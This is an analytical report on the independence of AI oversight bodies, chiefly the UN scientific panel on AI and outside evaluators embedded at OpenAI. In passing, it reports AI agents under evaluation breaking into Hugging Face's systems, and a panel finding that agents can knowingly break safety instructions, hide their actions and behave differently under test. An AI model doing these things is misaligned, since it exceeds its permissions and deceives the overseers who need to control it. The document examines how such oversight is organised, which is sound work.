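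The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. Its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They had a point about the practical effect, since by the appeal hearing on 6 October 2026 the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). At that hearing, the latest major step in the case, the chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed the court to block the appointees. The dispute is about how Kennedy chose the new members, so no court has examined whether vaccine makers had captured the old committee.

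## How independent are the bodies that advise governments on AI?

No AI advisory body has a voting record like that of FDA advisers, whose thousands of votes let researchers compare those with and without company ties. Most AI advisory bodies are young, and they rarely vote in public. The limited evidence comes from two studies of corporate influence on AI policy in general and from the histories of a few bodies, the most ambitious of which is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which began work in 2026.

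### What experts and journalists describe

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about whether and how AI companies try to capture American AI policy. The table shows the number of interviews in which each channel of influence came up. The last column gives examples of how each channel might affect a review body, which do not come from the study.

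| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company persuades a minister to ask a panel about one risk and not another |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet the officials who will receive the report |
| Academic capture | 10 | A company funds the researchers whose work the panel will read |
| Information management | 9 | A developer publishes flattering test results and keeps the rest private |
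| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Panel members defer to famous founders and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape the news coverage that panel members read |

The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, or would make regulators emphasise some goals to the detriment of others. The first two outcomes are close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

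The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Agenda-setting may lead the list because it is the most common method, or because people who follow AI policy talk about it a lot. The sample is also small. Even if the 17 experts had been chosen at random, 7 mentions would be compatible with anywhere from about 18% to 67% of all experts holding the same view. The list is most useful as a guide to where to look, and it is consistent with the history of the tobacco companies' research programme, which influenced which questions were studied but left the individual studies alone.

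In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for those patterns in 100 news articles. The articles covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

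The researchers define capture much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. An executive who tells a reporter that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, but openly, and may be right. Counting that as capture ignores whether policy changed and whether the change hurt the public. News articles are also a skewed sample of what companies do, because reporters cover summits and public quarrels but seldom the choice of a panel's members or the wording of its terms of reference. The 249 cases also cannot show whether companies have more influence than anyone else, because the researchers did not count attempts by campaigners or governments. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team accepts that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

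Neither study examined a particular review body and asked whether its findings had changed. For that, one has to look at the bodies themselves.

### Two earlier bodies

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI for American defence and security. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google for a decade and still sat on its parent company's board when the commission began work. The other 14 members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. At least a third of the commission therefore had close ties to companies that sold, or hoped to sell, computing services to the government.

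The commission initially met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in 2019, and by June 2020 a federal judge had ruled that the commission must release its records and comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings. The lawsuit let outsiders see the commission's work but did not change its membership.

The commission urged Congress in its March 2021 final report to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year by 2026. This recommendation is weak evidence of capture. More spending would probably have helped the members' companies, but it would also have helped universities, and many officials with no company ties wanted it because they feared falling behind China. The handling of Schmidt's interests is more troubling. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while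 chairing the commission without publicly disclosing the investments, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. If the rules did not require public disclosure, they did little to help the public judge the commission's advice.

In 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group on AI, whose 52 members included employees of Google, IBM and SAP. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described its work in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their examples included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, first asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry members, and others who wanted a positive message, then insisted on dropping the term "red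 lines". The published guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

This account comes from one participant, who had lost the argument. Some of his opponents did not work for companies, and he still considered the guidelines the best in the world. Industry members may well have weakened the group's advice, but lawmakers went further than the advice on at least one of the deleted points. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring, although it does not apply to military systems.

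Few experts are available to serve on such bodies. The European group also included the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who now sits on the UN panel, and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, one of the panel's main critics.

### Choosing forty members

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and short "thematic briefs" when they see a need. The reports summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand documents or to test an AI model.

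More than 2,600 people applied. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU), its educational and cultural agency (UNESCO) and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments could nominate candidates and had the final vote, but they could not choose from a longer list.

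The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, which stops one company from filling the panel but does not limit how many members come from the industry as a whole. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. (Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, negotiated at the UN on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries.) The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the four at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic.

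Four out of 40 is a lower share than on the FDA's drug committees, where members or consultants declared a conflict in 28% of appearances. But the four are not the only members with a commercial interest. Another is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. One founded Alibaba's cloud business, another co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and several of the academics have started AI companies.

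The panel's first report, published in July 2026, mentions some of these companies' products. It gives Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI's benefits to science, and it names Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat among many others in a passage on open models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). AlphaFold and Llama would be obvious examples for any panel, and the passage on open models names projects from at least eight countries, so this is hardly a sign of favouritism. But readers cannot find out whether the members who work for those companies drafted or reviewed the passages about them.

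The UN also has a body that makes no attempt to be independent of companies. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported in July 2026 that the UN and the ITU were convening an "AI for Good Global Commission", co-chaired by the chief executive of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda. Its members include a co-founder of Anthropic and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had served on Schmidt's commission. Such a commission can be useful if everyone understands that its members speak for their companies. But the public may confuse it with the scientific panel, since both have the UN's name on them.

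### Rules the panel has to write for itself

The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional and personal interest that might affect their impartiality, when they are nominated and throughout their term. It does not specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must stand aside.

Oweke blames the negotiations. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text that did not even establish how the panel should decide its rules of procedure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that sets rules on conflicts of interest and report approval. On the AI panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them to everyone, including themselves.

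Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the candidates' declarations were assessed before nomination, and that the UN agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal. He presents the panel as an example of how to do this well. Its critics complain that outsiders cannot see the results. Both can be right, because a confidential check may work well and still give the public no reason to trust it.

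The panel has not published a threshold for agreement either. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. How broad the consensus must be makes a big difference to the influence of a small group. Suppose that each of the 40 members has a 2% chance of objecting to a critical sentence, independently of the others. If a single objection is enough to remove the sentence, it survives 45% of the time. Now suppose that four of the members work for companies the sentence criticises, and that each of these has a 30% chance of objecting. The sentence then survives only about 12% of the time:

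0.98³⁶ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.48 × 0.24 ≈ 0.12.

If the panel instead keeps any sentence with no more than four objections, the same sentence survives about 97% of the time, even with the four company employees on the panel. Four members out of 40 would have little effect under a majority vote. If everyone has to agree, they can have a large effect by removing criticism, but they can't insert praise that the others reject.

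Real members persuade one another, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, described a similar effect in a June 2026 briefing to the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, she said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that readers should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that the pull of governments and of a field that depends heavily on industry money "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table", and that the members had felt it. She deserves credit for telling the panel's sponsors this directly, but she did not say which findings the members had struggled over.

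She and her co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described working methods that provide some protection. Members chose which of seven working groups to join, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A company employee who wanted to soften a passage would have had to do it in front of colleagues from other fields.

### Who pays for the panel

The General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. In its July report the panel thanks four donors, without whom it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's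 founder, Pierre Omidyar.

At the June briefing, Bengio told governments that the panel's one retreat, in Madrid, had been productive, and asked them to keep funding such meetings. A co-chair who has to ask for travel money is in a weaker position than a judge whose salary the law guarantees. The size of the difference depends on how much each donor gives, which the panel did not publish. The panel could offend a donor who gives a quarter of the money and carry on with a tighter budget, but it probably could not do so if that donor gave 90%.

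### The July critique

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel's independence so far, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the panel names its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. They write that this "is not evidence of capture", but complain that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

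They also object that the panel relies heavily on results from developers, or from groups close to them, for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. One example they give is the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. That estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, so calling it "developer-adjacent" needs more argument than they provide. Their general point is still a good one, because the panel's mandate is to review existing research, so it inherits any bias in that research, and companies pay for much of the research on AI. The panel could not sensibly exclude all of it, but it could tell readers which claims depend on developers' own reports and how much it has discounted them.

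Tucker and colleagues think the panel gives too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms of AI systems already in use. They note that these priorities resemble the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they say they do not doubt those members' integrity. If the priorities reflect a bias, industry influence is an unlikely source, since few companies want a UN panel to warn that their products may lead to catastrophe. Some critics of the industry respond that talk of distant catastrophe helps companies by distracting governments from present harms. But the panel also spent much of its report on children's safety, chatbots and mental health, and languages in which AI works poorly.

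Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a bias in the panel's definitions. The panel describes AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, and leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio traces the same drift through official definitions since 2019 and fears that it will make companies harder to hold responsible. The criticism of the wording is fair, but as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report attributes harm primarily to "design and deployment decisions", which people make.

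Tucker and colleagues end with five proposals:

1. The panel should publish its method, including how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities and handles minority views, and what counts as consensus.
2. It should publish records of its deliberations, such as meeting summaries, the evidence it received and its replies to outside experts.
3. Where members disagree, it should set out the competing views and how strong the evidence is for each.
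4. The public should see full declarations of members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and a standing committee should manage conflicts under clear recusal rules.
5. Donors should pay into a pool or a protected fund instead of earmarking their gifts, and a firewall should separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

The panel could adopt the first three itself, while the last two need action by governments and the UN Secretariat. Publishing the threshold for consensus would take almost no effort, and on the figures above it is the most informative thing the panel could disclose about the influence of its company members. Publishing records of deliberations is riskier, because a member whose employer or government dislikes dissent may speak more freely in private. Summaries without names would probably be wiser than transcripts.

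International bodies handle declarations of interest differently. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. The IPCC's approach would be the easiest for the AI panel to copy quickly. Tucker and colleagues prefer the fullest disclosure, because the panel's own work warns about the concentration of power in a few companies. Pooling donations would do less than they hope while there are only four donors, because a large donor can still threaten to leave the pool.

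The critics have ties of their own, which they disclosed. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither tie gives them an obvious reason to criticize the panel.

### Funders' ties and overlapping roles

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies that it assesses. Ahmed (2026) also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

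An acknowledged conflict is a reason for precautions, but it does not show that anyone's findings changed. The kind of tie also matters. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI gains when the company does well, and so has a reason to want a mild report. A foundation that once gave the company a research grant has no such stake, and may even want a harsh report. In the FDA studies, the type of tie mattered far more than whether one existed, and the same is probably true here. Disclosing amounts and conditions, as Tucker and colleagues had proposed in July, would have let readers judge this without waiting for a newspaper to investigate.

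The argument about Bengio's overlapping roles concerns influence of another kind. Besides co-chairing the UN panel, he has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. He sits on the European Union's scientific panel under the AI Act, and he chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl examined how two British arrangements fit with these roles:

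- In April 2025 the government announced plans to pay Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, £720,000 to provide staff for the safety report. There was no competition for the contract. The government carried out the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires but did not publish it.
- In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds AI safety research. The programme later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he also founded, for a project he leads.

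When a member of the House of Lords asked about the grant in October 2026, the government answered that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects to fund, but did not address the part of the question about declared interests and recusal. Kahl is concerned that each institution checks its own decision and none has to consider how the roles interact. He stresses that he is not accusing Bengio of anything.

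Governments that read several assessments of AI may assume that each one confirms the others. Yet the UN panel's report repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including for one of its central claims, that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because proof of harm may come too late to act on. Because the two reports also share a chair, Bengio, they provide much less confirmation than two separate reports would. Bengio is among the most qualified people in the world to chair either report, and as one of 40 panel members he could not have written its conclusions alone, but a government that wants an independent second opinion should still seek it from someone else.

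### The September brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in was the panel's first real test and the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released in an unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders met in New York.

According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably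 control such agents.

An adverse report is usually strong evidence against capture, as the earlier arithmetic showed. This one is somewhat weaker evidence, because the breach was already public and even a captured panel might have found it awkward to stay silent. Suppose again that one panel in five is captured, and that after such a breach 40% of captured panels and 90% of sound ones would criticise the developer. The criticism then lowers the probability of capture from 20% to 10%.

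Criticism of OpenAI is not a hard test of independence either for members who work at Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with it. (Microsoft's position is different because it is a major investor in OpenAI.) The finding about training methods is much better evidence of independence. It applies beyond OpenAI, and it implies that the companies employing some of the panel's members may be building agents with the same flaw. If those companies could veto the panel's conclusions, we would expect them to have vetoed this one.

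The brief does not rule out other interests. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, exists to develop AI that is safer by design, so a finding that current training methods are dangerous supports the case for its work. The finding may fit LawZero's mission simply because he founded it in response to the same evidence. Outside specialists can test the finding on its merits, but Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

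### Independence from governments

During the negotiations, almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but independence from governments was far more contentious. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a light guiding role and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions had merit. A panel that ignores governments may write reports that nobody uses. But at the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, approval has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised.

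The AI panel has no such approval stage. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. This answers some of the doubts that Tucker and colleagues raised about filtering by states, but it leaves other means of influence, including nominations, donations and the terms of reference. The terms already exclude military AI, so the panel decided it had to leave out malicious uses of chemical and biological technology that touch on military matters. To its credit, the panel tells readers about this gap.

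Counting only the four members employed by American companies misses those with ties to governments. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is the managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Japan is one of the panel's donors.

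The UN is an interested party too. Its agencies compete for money and for control of digital policy, and Oweke reports that governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates it. Staff from other UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the July report, though the three people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on content. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion is cautious and reasonable, but adopting it would give the UN, the panel's sponsor, a larger role. A firewall between the scientists and the secretariat would make it easier to believe that the idea came from the scientists.

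The September brief is weak evidence of how the panel would treat a government, because it concerned a company's agents and safeguards. A harder test may come in 2027, when the panel is due to deliver its first full annual report. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference in a review scheduled for the same year. The members will therefore be writing about how governments handle AI while those governments prepare to decide the panel's future.

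## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI?

The UN panel cannot test AI models, so it relies on results that others publish. Many come from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Others come from universities, government institutes and specialist evaluators such as METR, which give a model tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, for example whether it will deceive a user. These evaluators judge a company's product much as a financial auditor judges its accounts, but they mostly need the company's permission to do so.

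### Who grants access, who pays and who may publish

A private evaluator can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The developer also decides which version and internal records the evaluator sees, and for how long. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo evaluates whether AI models covertly work against their developers.

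OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol for an assessment in June 2026. METR could use the final model, a second version that METR calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to some of METR's questions about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before METR could post it (METR, 2026).

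METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers know that OpenAI could have asked for changes, but not whether it did. Lawyers have a good reason to check a report for trade secrets. Giving the communications staff a veto is harder to justify, because their job is to protect the company's reputation.

Payment from the companies being assessed is a smaller problem in AI than it was in Gujarat, where polluting factories paid their own auditors, because some AI evaluators refuse it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Evaluators that refuse fees need other funding. Some comes from philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press calls unpredictable and insufficient. It has published a plan for developers to pay into a common fund.

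An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer for access to its models. Without access to the next model, it has little to publish and may lose staff and donors, so future access can be worth as much to it as a fee. In the renewal formula given earlier, the gain from a lenient report can therefore be access rather than money.

### The September pledges

The pledges followed the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst risks may arise in that period. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, and an outsider cannot learn these by questioning the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

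The proposed remedy was the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records and staff. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, publicly called for developers to bring in such evaluators. Anthropic pledged employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

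Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Their tasks and terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Notable terms |
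|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment is only preliminarily agreed |
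| Transluce | How good OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks from early December; a public report, but only on released models |

This is less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she suggests imagining being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

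OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a short trial is reasonable, since an outsider who can read everything is also a security risk, and a trial can expose problems before they do much harm. But as far as the published accounts show, Altman's pledge did not mention a trial, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz still thinks the four were good choices and is glad OpenAI is doing the work, since nobody was forcing it to.

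The arrangement is voluntary, which is also its main weakness. OpenAI chose the evaluators and decides how much each may examine. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible things to screen for, though a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

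### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's terms are the most detailed that either side has described. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that demanding tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their written reasoning would reveal it. One report will cover the claim about training, and the other will cover the other three. Each must give Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

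OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Suppose Apollo concluded that one stage of training had rewarded models for hiding their mistakes, and supported this with examples from the training data. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove the examples as confidential. The public would then see a serious charge without the evidence for it, which OpenAI could dispute much more easily. Apollo may tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to check them, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

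The terms for conversations are stricter. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to freely. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee, whether or not that employee is on the list, unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

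There is a case for the attestation rule, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip about another team, and a careful newspaper would also want a second source. But it is odd that the assessed party can serve as that source. If it refuses, Apollo can still rely on documents it has seen that support the employee's account, so the rule matters most for things that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's instruction to ignore a warning.

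The public can learn little from a refusal. Suppose employees tell Apollo 100 damaging things, and half are accurate. An honest company would attest to the 50 accurate statements and refuse the 50 that are wrong. A less honest company might also refuse half of the accurate ones, making 75 refusals. Only a third of the statements it refused would be true, so a reader who learned of a single refusal would have no good reason to suspect a cover-up. Only someone who already knew how many of the statements were accurate could learn anything from the difference between 50 refusals and 75. Apollo's staff might have a fair idea of that number, but they could not publish the statements to show why.

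Even so, the right to describe these limits is valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo seems to have used this right early. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Second Sight disclosed similar limits at the Post Office only in its final report.

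An inconclusive report could still mislead. If Apollo writes that it found no sign of subversion in the material it saw, OpenAI can quote the finding and leave out "in the material it saw". Readers would then get the false reassurance that makes capture harmful, even if Apollo softened nothing.

Transluce's terms are looser in one respect and stricter in two. Its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. But OpenAI may ask it to redact "other non-public information" as well as intellectual property, and almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo had argued for embedding largely because some of the worst risks may arise before release, so this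 rule withholds much of what embedding was meant to reveal from the public, though not from the committee.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard meant to set "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company that provides an AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers specific ties, such as whether any of the evaluation staff also work for the company. METR used the standard for a May 2026 report on several developers' risks, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

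Readers can learn about an evaluation's conditions from a checklist of this kind, but the checklist does not necessarily improve those conditions. For example, an evaluator that OpenAI had kept away from its staff could fill in the form honestly and still have no access to them.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks for much more. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

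1. Developers should use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them and that accept no payment depending on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and speak freely to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and should protect only a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
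4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, so they were asking for conditions that would help their own organisations. The conditions may still be reasonable, and most would be familiar to a financial auditor.

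OpenAI's pilot meets part of the second condition because it involves four organisations with different skills. Transluce's direct line to the board's committee meets part of the third, but the redaction terms fall short because "non-public information" is far broader than the letter's list. Nobody can judge the fourth until an evaluator publishes something OpenAI dislikes. The fifth is the furthest from being met.

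### Five objections to the evaluators' independence

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed case that the evaluators are not independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Some readers involved in the Forum replied by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. In response, Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard is full of loopholes.

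METR's own policy has a good test for these objections. METR asks staff to write down each potential conflict in full and then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

AEF-1's checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under assessment or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then helped with METR's May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report does not mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to its published account of GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

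Scientific journals have long required disclosure of past interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator could read it as covering a former job. But a checklist is meant to remind people of what they might otherwise leave out, and AEF-1's does not mention former jobs.

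The objection is sound, although the remedy should be disclosure rather than a ban. Many of the people who best understand how OpenAI trains its models used to do that work, so assessors and the company share a pool of experts, as happens with the FDA's medical experts. OpenAI has recognised the problem, since its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its pilot. Cooling-off periods usually make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses.

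In November 2026, before Anthropic's planned public offering, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. During the assessment, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. The AEF-1 answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate because the evaluator did not work at Anthropic at the time.

METR disclosed the talks itself, in the section of the assessment that Bak-Coleman cites. Its practice was therefore better than the standard, and readers could discount the report if they wished. The report's content also offers some reassurance about METR's independence. It described a significant acceleration and, according to NPR, prompted concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. One might expect a report written to please Anthropic to play this down, though some investors would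 find it attractive.

But disclosure doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive. Laffont and Tirole noted that a future job is a more common reward than a bribe. METR could have asked the evaluator to stand aside once the talks began. It would have lost one person's work on one report, a small loss unless that person had skills that nobody else on the team had. By METR's own test, many reasonable outsiders would trust the assessment somewhat less, and AEF-1 should include a question about this situation.

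**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 forbids the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not forbid a rival from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

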